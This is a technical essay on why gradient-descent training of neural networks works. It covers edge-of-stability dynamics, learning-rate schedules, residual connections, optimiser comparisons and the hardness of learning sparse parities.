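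### Averaging out the oscillation

The runs don't diverge because the curvature, which the calculation above treats as fixed, changes as the network's weights move. For example, the loss L = ½yx² has curvature y in the x direction. Its slope in the y direction is x²/2, which is positive on both sides of x = 0, so after a swing in either direction the next step lowers y and therefore the curvature.

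Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, so that the limit is 20, and the run starts with y = 21 and x = 1. The first step takes x to −1.1 and y to 20.95. As the swings in x grow, y falls faster. After ten steps the swings have reached 1.82 and y is 19.92, just below the limit. The swings then shrink, because they have removed the excess curvature that made them grow.

The same thing happens in a network whenever its weights oscillate along the direction of largest curvature. The gradient then contains a term that changes sign with each swing and cancels out over time, and a smaller term, ½x²∇S, that doesn't cancel, where x is the size of the swing and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. Because of this smaller term, each step also lowers the sharpness a little. Training on the loss pushes the sharpness up, oscillation pushes it down, and the two effects balance at 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability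 Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a simple function with this behaviour and proved that the final sharpness is close to 2/η for a large region of starting points.

Predicting every swing in a real network is hopeless, because several directions usually oscillate at once and affect one another. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, predict the average path instead. When a single direction oscillates, the average weights w follow

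dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. They don't need to measure σ², because only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η. They call the resulting smooth path a central flow, and a more general version covers any number of oscillating directions.

For a vision transformer, the weights on the central flow stayed close to the actual weights, while those on gradient flow (the limit of infinitely small steps) drifted far away. The central flow also predicted the size of the oscillations and the smoothed loss curve. Loss never rises along the central flow, which recovers a form of the steady progress that the descent lemma can no longer guarantee. The learning rate sets both how fast the weights move and the limit on sharpness, which changes the path they take. The method also works for RMSProp, an adaptive optimiser similar to Adam, and shows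 how RMSProp steers the weights towards regions where it can take larger steps.

This is good evidence for the claim of Simon and colleagues that a theory can predict averages without tracking details. But the derivation is informal, and its predictions get worse at very large learning rates and are often less accurate with cross-entropy. It covers only training on the full dataset, without minibatch noise. No one knows why the sharpness rises in the first place. Computing a central flow also requires the gradient and curvature of the network's own loss at every point along the way, which takes more work than training the network. So although the method explains the path of a run, developers can't use it to predict beforehand how low the loss will go.

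### A convex formula for language models

Developers train language models with minibatches and usually with Adam, so central flows don't yet cover them. The best evidence of regularity in their training concerns the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during a run. The popular cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually from start to finish. Another, warmup-stable-decay, keeps it constant for most of the run and then lowers it to zero in a final cooldown. The loss drops suddenly when the cooldown begins, and the two schedules end at about the same loss.

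Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found both features in a formula from convex theory. The formula gives an upper limit on how far the expected loss at the last step of SGD can lie above the loss at a chosen target point. It has two parts:

- The first part is D²/2 divided by the sum of all the learning rates so far, where D is the distance from the start to the target. It shrinks as training goes on.
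- The second part comes from the size of the steps, including their noise. It grows with the learning rate and with G², where G is the typical length of a minibatch gradient, and late steps can weigh heavily in it.

The second part explains why a cooldown helps. With a constant learning rate, a step k steps before the end contributes an amount proportional to 1/k. Over 100,000 steps the fractions 1/k add up to about 12, and the total keeps growing with the length of the run. Lowering the rate towards the end shrinks the largest contributions. With the best starting rate for each schedule, the limit after T = 100,000 steps is about 3.6 × DG/√T for a constant rate. It is 2.7 × DG/√T with a cooldown over the last fifth of the run, and 2 × DG/√T if the rate falls in a straight line from the first step to the last.

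Schaipp and colleagues compared the formula with the loss curves of a 210-million-parameter language model of the same type as Meta's Llama models. The formula shows the same sudden drop during the cooldown and near-tie between the two schedules. It also correctly implies that the best peak learning rate for cosine is about twice that for warmup-stable-decay. The formula matches the shape of the curves but can't predict the value of the loss, because nobody knows D or G for a real network and the researchers set both to 1.

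The agreement was close enough to help choose learning rates for longer runs. The researchers trained models with 124 million and 210 million parameters for 50,000 steps. To extend training to 100,000 steps, the formula recommended cutting the learning rate to 52.5% of its original value, and to extend it to 200,000, to 37.5%. This lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with leaving the rate unchanged, an improvement that would otherwise have required training for about 6% or 7% longer.

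In a second test, the formula predicted that the best learning rate for a straight-line schedule would be about twice the best rate for a schedule with a 20% cooldown. Measurements on the smaller model agreed almost exactly. As the formula also predicted, the straight-line schedule reached a lower loss, 2.9535 compared with 2.9660 for the best run with a 20% cooldown.

Both language models are small by current standards, and they were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, whereas the theorem is about SGD. Still, this is the strongest example of a formula from optimisation theory improving the training of a language model, and there would be no reason to expect that improvement if training were pure trial and error.

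### The river-valley explanation

Schaipp and colleagues discuss another explanation for the drop in loss during the cooldown. Wen and colleagues hypothesise that the loss resembles a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. A high learning rate carries the weights quickly downstream but keeps them bouncing between the walls. The cooldown lets them settle on the floor. Wen and colleagues attribute this shape to some tokens being much harder to predict from the preceding text than others.

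Suppose the loss is 50x² plus a term that falls slowly as y increases. If noise keeps x about 0.1 away from zero, the first term adds 0.5 to the loss, however large y has become. If the cooldown reduces that distance to 0.01, the first term adds only 0.005. The loss drops at once, although the progress in y happened earlier. A developer who compared two runs just before the cooldown could therefore choose the wrong one, because the run with the higher learning rate may have a higher loss even though it has made more progress in y.

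Central flows give a similar picture, in which the average path runs close to the valley floor while the actual weights bounce above it. But Schaipp and colleagues think their explanation may be much simpler, because it needs no special landscape. They found the same drop in a convex problem with only two parameters. In their simulations, the drop is clear only if the gradients don't shrink to zero. Minibatch noise or kinks in the loss could keep them from doing so.

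The two explanations are compatible. If the floor of the valley in the example is a straight slope, the valley is convex and the convex formula would apply to it. Schaipp and colleagues cite an observation that the curvature of the loss increases during the cooldown. Their formula can't explain this because it doesn't include the curvature, and the river-valley picture could explain it only if the valley also got narrower. The curvature may increase because a lower learning rate raises the limit on sharpness at the edge of stability, though researchers have established that limit only for training without minibatches.

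### Why the loss need not be convex

The losses of language models are not exactly convex, despite the formula's success, because a single barrier between two networks is enough to rule out convexity. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also point out that the loss generally curves downward in some directions, even where training looks like movement along a valley. Schaipp and colleagues mention the possibility that the losses are nearly convex, but say that they have no explanation for the formula's match with real training.

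The formula could match anyway because it depends only on the schedule, the distance D and the gradient length G. Convexity is enough to prove it, but a non-convex loss can respond to the learning rate in the same way. The formula also doesn't need the curvature to stay below 2/η, so the edge of stability rules out the proofs based on smoothness but not this formula.

The target point in the theorem doesn't have to be the global minimum. Schaipp and colleagues suggest that it could be the local minimum closest to the start. In the loss with two valleys, a run that starts at θ = 0.6 stays where the loss is convex, so the theory describes its approach to θ = 1 even though the other valley is deeper. For the same reason, two language models could both follow the formula closely and still end in regions with a barrier between them.

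## How architecture and hardware make the search work

Engineers had spent years adjusting the architectures, starting weights and update rules of the networks in those experiments until gradient descent worked on them, so the networks were not a random sample. According to the local-search view's second premise, training succeeds because of this work and fast hardware. One way to test the premise is to remove one of these factors and see how much worse training gets.

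### Why depth makes gradients vanish or explode

Suppose a network is a chain of 101 layers with one weight each, so that its output is the input x times all 101 weights. The slope of the output with respect to any one weight is x times the product of the other 100. That product is about 0.00003 (0.9¹⁰⁰) if every weight is 0.9, and about 13,800 (1.1¹⁰⁰) if every weight is 1.1. With x = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss whose slope with respect to the output is 1, one step moves each weight by about 0.000003 in the first case and by nearly 1,400 in the second. Researchers call these two cases vanishing and exploding gradients.

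In a real network each layer has a matrix of weights, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each matrix in turn, working back from the output. It also multiplies by the slope of each layer's nonlinear function. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 1/4, so ten sigmoid layers can shrink the gradient about a millionfold unless large weights make up for it.

Engineers can keep the factors close to 1 at the start of training by choosing the right spread for the random weights. A hidden unit adds up d inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If the inputs have an average square of 1 and the weights are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the sum has an average square of dσ². Setting σ to 1/√d keeps this at 1. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, the right value is 0.01. A value of 0.009 would shrink the signal to 0.9 times its size at every layer, and 0.011 would enlarge it to 1.1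 times its size. ReLU removes about half of the average square, so ReLU networks need a σ that is √2 times as large. The same calculation works for the gradient as it passes back through layers of equal width. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to derive learning rates for several optimisers.

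Initialisation only controls the starting point. As training changes the weights, normalisation keeps correcting the scale of the values each layer produces. If all the weights of a layer grow by 10%, so does the spread of its values. Normalisation divides by that spread, so the result stays the same. Since the layer still computes the same function of its input, the gradient that passes back through it doesn't change either.

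A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). If F has slope f, the whole layer has slope 1 + f, and the gradient passes through even when f is close to zero. With f = 0.01 in each of 100 layers, the slopes multiply to about 2.7, and with f = −0.01 to about 0.37. This only works while f is small, because f = 0.1 would bring back the factor of 13,800. Some designs therefore multiply F by 1/L in a network with L layers. If f was at most 1 before the rescaling, the product stays below 2.72 at any depth.

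### The 56-layer network

By 2015, careful initialisation and normalisation had made it possible to train networks with tens of layers, but extra layers could still make the result worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained networks without residual connections on a standard set of small photographs. A network with 56 layers ended with a higher error than one with 20 layers, even on its training photographs.

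Memorisation can't explain this, because it would have lowered the training error. The deeper network was also able to represent a good solution. With the 20 trained layers copied into it and the other 36 set to pass their input on unchanged, it would do exactly as well as the smaller network. Gradient descent didn't find that solution or any other as good.

He and colleagues then added residual connections, which needed no extra parameters. A group of layers could now pass its input on unchanged if its weights were simply close to zero. They made the same comparison on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, with these error rates on unseen images:

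| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

On the small photographs, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.97% with 56 and 6.43% with 110. The test error of a plain network with 110 layers stayed above 60%. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%, which He and colleagues blamed on overfitting, since the network was very large for so little data.

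He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to have caused this problem, because their plain networks used normalisation and the gradients they measured had a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly. Training for three times as long didn't remove the problem, so a moderately faster computer wouldn't have helped.

Residual connections don't remove every difficulty with depth. The 110-layer network needed a lower learning rate than normal for roughly its first 400 steps. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) repeated the comparison with simplified networks. It reports that going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by about 3.5 in plain networks and 1.5 in residual ones.

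### What a theorem adds

Even if a deep residual network can represent a shallower one, gradient descent might get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than what the shallower one achieves. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, ruled out part of this possibility. He considered networks with the output

p = w·(x + Vf(x)),

where w is a list of weights, V is a matrix of weights, and f can be a network of any depth. He proved, under mild smoothness conditions, that no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor, w*·x.

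The main step of the proof shows how to improve any setting that does worse than the linear predictor. Shamir found a small change to w and V together that moves each prediction from p to approximately

p − t(p − w*·x),

where t is a small positive number. Every prediction then moves a little way towards that of the linear predictor. Standard losses are convex in the prediction, even though they aren't convex in the weights, so the average loss falls. The setting therefore wasn't a local minimum. (The case w = 0 needs a separate argument, because changing V then has no effect.)

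A residual connection can let training continue when a ReLU unit is stuck. The single ReLU unit from the section on guarantees outputs v·max(0, wx), which can get stuck at zero, where the loss has no slope with respect to either weight. With a residual connection and an output weight u, the output becomes u(x + v·max(0, wx)). Even if the ReLU part stays at zero, training can still adjust u and fit a straight line through the origin.

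But matching a linear predictor is a weak standard. In the earlier example with five data points, the bad local minimum had a loss of 18 and a better setting had 14. The best straight line through those points has a loss of about 21.2, so even the bad minimum would meet Shamir's standard. His theorem also covers only one residual unit, whereas real networks stack many, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches a local minimum. He did prove that SGD does at least about as well as any linear predictor, but for a modified architecture. Shamir describes training as solving a non-convex problem with "local search procedures", so one can prove guarantees about training and still call it a search.

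### Why transformers suit both gradients and GPUs

Long texts cause the same problem as deep networks. Before transformers, language models were usually recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which read one token at a time and update an internal state after each. For the network to learn that the thousandth token depends on the first, the gradient has to pass back through 999 updates. If each update multiplied it by 0.99, only about 0.00004 of it would remain. An LSTM has components that can hold this factor close to 1, but the gradient still has to pass through every update.

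In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from all the positions before it. The thousandth token can therefore use information from the first directly, and the gradient between them passes through at most as many steps as the network has layers, however long the text is. Attention also lets a GPU, which does many calculations at once, process all the positions in a layer together during training, whereas an LSTM has to process tokens one after another. However, the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the length of the text.

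Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how many more operations LSTMs need than transformers to reach the same loss. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as many operations at a fairly high loss and 29 times as many at a lower loss. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their estimate of the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a factor of about 350, but that is far beyond the scale of their experiments. By comparison, separate changes to the normalisation, optimiser and learning-rate schedule of a small transformer each made a difference of less than a factor of two.

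These figures probably understate the transformer's practical advantage, because they count operations but don't reflect how many a GPU can do at once. They also understate the value of normalisation, which, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, mainly makes training more stable and reliable.

### How much computation a run takes

Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, because each token requires two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

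For example, training a language model with a billion parameters (10⁹) on 20 billion tokens of text (2 × 10¹⁰) takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Many researchers treat this ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed computing budget. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, would finish the training in 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. A processor that does 10¹¹ operations a second would need 38 years.

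Larger runs need many chips. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia trained a model with 72 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters, here 8 billion, for each token. The rule gives 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations, close to the figure of about 5 × 10²² in the paper. At the speed above, this would take one chip nearly four years, or a thousand chips 33 hours if they lost no time exchanging data.

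Fast hardware makes it practical to take enough steps of gradient descent on a large enough network, though it doesn't improve any single step. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a good architecture helps more as the compute budget grows. The contributions of architecture and hardware are therefore hard to separate. A researcher with a slow processor would have had little reason to prefer transformers, because their measured advantage is smallest in small runs.

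### How much the optimiser matters

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all parameters. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter with a steady gradient of 0.001 moves about as far as one with a steady gradient of 10. This partly compensates for differences in gradient size between layers. AdamW, the usual version for language models, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

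Muon, a newer method, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It averages recent gradients into a matrix. Applied directly, this matrix would usually change the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in the rest, so Muon first makes all these changes about equally strong. If the averaged gradient has 3 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update has roughly 1 in both diagonal positions. Muon does this with a short series of matrix multiplications, which GPUs are built to do quickly.

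Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimisers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuning the settings of each. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best of them to reach the same loss at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Some researchers have claimed that Muon and similar methods need only half as much computation as AdamW, but Wen and colleagues found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only its learning rate could make training twice as fast, a larger gain than any of the new optimisers offered.

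Qiu, Chen and colleagues dispute that Muon's advantage over AdamW declines with model size. When they used a calculated rule to adjust the learning rate and other settings for model size, Muon and two related methods stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rule, the advantage soon disappeared. Such comparisons are sensitive to small differences in loss because a language model's loss falls so slowly as computation increases. They estimate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in the computation needed to reach it.

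Khona and colleagues provide the evidence at the largest scale. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, and its advantage grew when each step used a larger batch of text, which engineers can divide among more chips. But a lower loss didn't mean better results on every task. At 72 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon had a higher average than the AdamW model on programming tests (63.5% compared with 59.0%) but a lower one on mathematics (80.8% compared with 84.0%). The two runs used different batch sizes, so the optimiser may not fully explain these differences.

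Which optimiser does better also depends on whether the comparison fixes the amount of data or the training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, trained small language and image models on a single GPU. With the same data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With the same training time, AdamW did better on language, because the basic version of Muon they used spent more than half of that time calculating its updates. Faster implementations exist, so this ranking may not hold for large models. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, report that the ranking after fine-tuning reverses with enough pretraining data, so that models trained with AdamW do better than models trained with Muon.

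The differences between well-tuned modern optimisers are much smaller than the difference between a transformer and an LSTM. This supports the second premise's claim about architecture. It also suggests that successful training doesn't depend on a particular update rule, as long as the rule uses the gradient and is well tuned.

### The search that people did

When researchers find that gradient descent can't train an architecture, such as a very deep plain network, they usually drop it or change it. The architectures in use today have survived decades of this selection, so their success doesn't show that gradient descent would work on a typical architecture. People did part of the search by trying designs and keeping the ones that trained, and fast hardware helped them do it. A thousand of the chips in the earlier example could train a thousand different billion-parameter models in 83 hours.

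The selection also depends on which computers are available. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She argues that this can make good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current language models, warning that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect rivals such as text diffusion, even if these would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also shape the design of hardware.

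The best language models are trained with a narrow range of optimisers. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looked at 28 of the highest-scoring models and found that every disclosed optimiser was a variant of Adam or Muon. The makers of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The narrow range could mean that other methods are worse, or that few people have spent enough time and money tuning them.

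The LSTM comparison has the same weakness. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers took years to find good settings for transformers. They admit that similar effort on LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they warn that some designs may look poor in small runs and do well only in large ones. Researchers who test ideas in small runs and keep whatever improves the result would miss such designs, much as 2-opt missed the shortest trip through five cities.

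Selection can't be the whole explanation, however. If researchers had merely picked the architectures that happened to work on their test problems, we would expect those architectures to fail on new problems. But residual networks, which He and colleagues developed for classification, also did well on object detection.

### Does designed trainability favour the other side?

If engineers can build networks that gradient descent trains reliably, a defender of the tractable view could cite this as evidence too. The rule for initial weights came from a calculation, and so did the rules that Qiu, Chen and colleagues used to keep Muon's advantage steady. The hardness theorems are compatible with this argument, because any guarantee needs a restriction, and choosing a trainable architecture is one way to supply it.

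Keeping the gradient at a reasonable size helps explain why training succeeds, but it doesn't make training tractable in the strict sense. It ensures that the early layers receive a usable signal, but following that signal may still lead to a poor solution or make progress very slowly. The 56-layer plain network had normalised layers and healthy gradients, and it still did worse than the 20-layer one.

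Kaiming He and colleagues found by experiment that residual connections solved the problem, but left the problem's cause for future work. Shamir's theorem, published three years later, guarantees much less than they had observed. Engineers can now calculate in advance whether a new architecture's gradients will keep their size, but they still have to train it, or at least a smaller version, to learn how low its loss will go.

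## How general the search is

John Wentworth's definition, mentioned earlier, requires a search to score well on any objective from a broad class, and gradient descent seems to meet it. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, points to networks reaching human-level Go in 2016 and, more recently, writing code and solving competition maths problems. The architectures and data differ from task to task, but the update rule hardly changes.

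A list of successes doesn't show which problems gradient descent fails to solve. To find out, researchers construct tasks that a small network could solve with the right weights, and check whether gradient descent finds such weights. The task they have studied most is parity.

### A pattern without partial credit

In a sparse parity task, each input is a string of n random bits. The label is "odd" or "even", depending on the number of 1s in k fixed positions that the learner doesn't know. If the positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 101100 has three 1s there, so its label is "odd". There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 positions out of 50, and about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 out of 100.

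Identifying the right choice takes very little data. Each random example contradicts about half of the wrong candidates, so 25 examples almost always leave only one of the 19,600, and 60 examples are almost always enough to identify 10 positions out of 100. The hard part is the computation. If all the labels are correct, each example is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and Gauss–Jordan elimination, whose status as a search was in dispute earlier, solves these equations in polynomial time. If even a small share of the labels is wrong, elimination no longer works, and researchers believe every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k.

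A local search relies on partly correct candidates scoring better than wholly wrong ones, which doesn't happen with parity. Suppose the relevant positions are 1, 2 and 3, and a candidate uses 1, 2 and 4. Its labels differ from the true ones whenever bits 3 and 4 differ, which happens half the time, so it gets 50% of the labels right, the same as a candidate with no correct positions.

The gradient has the same problem. With labels of +1 and −1 and a squared-error loss, the gradient depends on the labels only through averages of the label times some function of the input. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to at most the function's average square. If that average square is 1 and there are 19,600 candidates, the average squared correlation is at most 1/19,600, and a typical correlation is at most 1/140. For parities of 10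 positions out of 100, a typical correlation is at most about one in 4 million. The gradient is therefore almost the same whichever candidate is right. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) gives a general bound on the gradient's variation between uncorrelated targets, which is inversely proportional to the number of targets.

Sampling noise easily hides a correlation as small as 1/140. An average over B examples has a random error of about 1/√B, so detecting this correlation takes about 19,600 examples, as many as there are candidates.

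Complexity theorists study this situation with the statistical-query model, in which the learner can request the approximate average of any function of the input and label but never sees an individual example. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound for parity on the order of nᵏ queries if the noise in the answers stays constant. A gradient averaged over many examples is a list of such answers, so with constant noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks of limited size need at least about nᵏ⁻¹ steps. For 10 positions out of 100, the conjectured minimum is about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take about 30,000 years at a million steps a second.

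The bound applies to an unknown parity, and finding the positions may not be the only difficulty. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the statistical-query argument can't explain why a single, fixed parity is hard, since one could build the answer into the algorithm. Yet in practice gradient methods learn the parity of all n bits no more easily than parities of fewer bits, even though there are no positions to find.

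### Progress that the loss doesn't show

Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities with up to 30 bits and up to 4 relevant positions. They tried 15 network configurations, from single units with unusual activation functions to ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which 5 or more of the 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew at roughly the rate given by the lower bound. Small transformers also succeeded, but only with larger batches and Adam.

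In most of these runs, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. Several observations count against explaining this as blind search that eventually got lucky. Blind guessing is as likely to succeed on the first try as on any later one, yet none of a million runs finished much sooner than usual. Runs with the same starting weights but different examples took about the same time. Widening the network also stopped helping beyond a certain point, whereas making more guesses in parallel would have kept saving time.

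Barak and colleagues show where the signal comes from with a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. They write each bit as +1 or −1, so the label is the product of the relevant bits. The loss is minus the label times the unit's output. The unit is active when most of the bits are +1. A gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times that weight's bit, counting inputs that leave the unit inactive as zero.

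Suppose there are five bits and the label is the product of the first two. For the first weight, the label times bit 1 is bit 2, because any bit times itself is 1. Bit 2 is usually +1 when most bits are, and the average is 0.1875. For the third weight, the label times bit 3 is a product of three bits, and the average is −0.0625. So the first step raises the two relevant weights and slightly lowers the other three, even though a single unit can't compute the label. The difference between relevant and irrelevant weights shrinks as the number of bits grows. When the label is the product of k out of n bits and k is even, detecting the difference takes about nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

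Another of their networks shows why the loss stays flat while the weights improve. It multiplies several weighted sums, each over its own group of bits. Suppose there are three groups of 100 bits, with one relevant bit in each, and all the weights start at 1. With infinitely small steps and exact gradients, only the weights on the three relevant bits change. Each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Because the three stay equal, that product is the square of the weight itself, so each weight equals 1/(1 − t) at time t.

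| Time | Relevant weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0% |

The other 99 bits in a group typically shift the sum by about 10 either way, so the relevant bit has little effect on the output until its weight gets close to 10, when 90% of the time has passed. Barak and colleagues prove that as the groups grow, the flat phase takes up almost the whole run. In ordinary networks, they found that the largest change in any weight since the start also grew steadily while the loss stayed flat.

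The theorem for ordinary ReLU networks requires special starting weights and batches of about nᵏ examples, but the experiments succeeded with random starting weights and sometimes with one example per step. The experiments were also small, and on larger problems the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend.

On a parity, the gradient guides the search but saves much less time than in the earlier comparison with random steps. Gradient descent is not much better than trying every set of k positions in turn, which also takes about nᵏ attempts.

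Parity can also be part of a task that looks natural. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) used sets of k small images of lines, with each image labelled +1 or −1, and trained networks to predict the product of the labels. Networks trained only on the product did far worse after 20,000 steps than networks also trained on the individual labels did after 2,500. The gap grew rapidly with k.

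### Natural inputs and natural targets

The hardness theorems for exact training rely on data designed to be difficult. Parity is hard to learn even on random inputs, but strings of random bits are unlike photographs. Shamir's theorems in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) suggest that neither well-behaved inputs nor a well-behaved target is enough alone to make learning tractable.

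For well-behaved inputs, he considers targets that repeat periodically along some direction, such as cos(w·x), where w is an unknown list of numbers. A small network can compute such targets. If the inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, the average product of the target and a candidate cos(v·x) is

½(e^(−‖v − w‖²/2) + e^(−‖v + w‖²/2)).

Suppose w has length 10. A candidate v with the same direction and length 9 gives about 0.30, and one with length 5 gives about 0.000002. The loss therefore slopes noticeably only when v is close to w or −w. In 50 dimensions, the points within distance 1 of w make up 10⁻⁵⁰ of the volume of a ball with radius 10, so a random starting point is almost never that close to w.

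Shamir points out that such a loss is flat nearly everywhere, yet may have no bad local minima or saddle points. So even if the landscape conjecture held for a network's loss, gradient descent might not find a good solution in a reasonable time.

For well-behaved targets, he considers a sum of a few ReLU units, cut off at 1, and a learning algorithm whose predictions stay the same when all the inputs are rotated or stretched. Gradient descent has this property if the inputs are first whitened, a common preprocessing step that gives them equal spread in every direction. Stretching the inputs can turn one of these targets into almost any other, so an algorithm of this kind that could learn a single target on every input distribution could learn nearly all of them. That would contradict cryptographers' assumption that it is hard to find the shortest vector in a high-dimensional lattice (a regular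 grid of points). But the theorem shows only that each target has some input distribution on which such an algorithm fails, and real data may never resemble it.

Cryptography also provides functions that no efficient method can learn. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and its outputs look random to anyone who lacks the key and has only feasible computing time. A large enough network could compute one with the key stored in its weights. But as Furman explains in a reply to a reader, a training method that found those weights in polynomial time would break the encryption. This limit applies to every efficient learner, whereas difficulty with parity without label noise is a weakness of gradient descent in particular, because Gaussian elimination solves that problem quickly.

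### A network that can run any learning algorithm

One theorem appears to contradict this. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that if some algorithm can learn a task from examples in polynomial time, SGD can train a polynomial-size network with suitable starting weights to do almost as well. The designer doesn't need to know which function the network will have to learn. These tasks include parity, which can't be learned efficiently in the statistical-query model.

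This is possible because each step uses a single example. The contributions of different examples to the gradient nearly cancel when averaged over all inputs, but the gradient for one example can carry the exact bits of that example. Abbe and Sandon build a network in which some of the weights serve as memory, and each update makes the network carry out part of another learning algorithm, which for parity could be elimination. They also prove that this method fails if each step uses the full gradient with a tiny amount of added noise. For large n, the accuracy on parities then stays within 2^(−n/10) of guessing even after 2^(n/10) steps.

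*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that how general SGD is depends on batch size and numerical precision. In a batch of 1,000, each example contributes about a thousandth of the average gradient. If the computer keeps much finer differences than that, the details of single examples survive, and SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If the rounding error is larger than the sampling noise of the average, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query learner. At a given precision, the large batches that developers use for language models move training towards the statistical-query limit.

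The universality theorem doesn't describe ordinary training, because it relies on starting weights designed to encode a learning algorithm. SGD in effect writes to memory, and the loss doesn't have to guide the network gradually towards a solution. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to run a learning algorithm this way. Ordinary networks start from random weights. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD fails on parities if there is enough noise in the starting weights and the updates, provided the loss isn't too sensitive to small changes in the weights. They conjecture that networks with random starting weights fail on any target that has almost no correlation with what such networks compute.

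The theorem still rules out an unconditional claim that SGD on neural networks can't learn some efficiently learnable task. Anyone proving such a limit has to assume something about the starting weights, the noise or the batch size.

### Making a hard target easier

Success can also depend on the training data. Suppose we want to learn a parity of 10 bits out of 100, and we can choose the inputs so that each bit is +1 in 90% of the examples and −1 in the rest, which gives it an average of 0.8. The label times a relevant bit is the product of the other nine relevant bits, which averages 0.8⁹, or about 0.134. The label times an irrelevant bit is a product of eleven bits, which averages about 0.086. About 20,000 examples are usually enough to tell these averages apart for all 100 bits. If the bits are evenly random, both averages are zero, and this method can't identify the relevant bits.

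A learner that has found the ten positions in this way can also label uniformly random strings, even though it could not feasibly have learned to do so from such strings. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that efficient learners can learn some sets of Boolean functions from a suitable training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same, even if the learners can adapt to the data.

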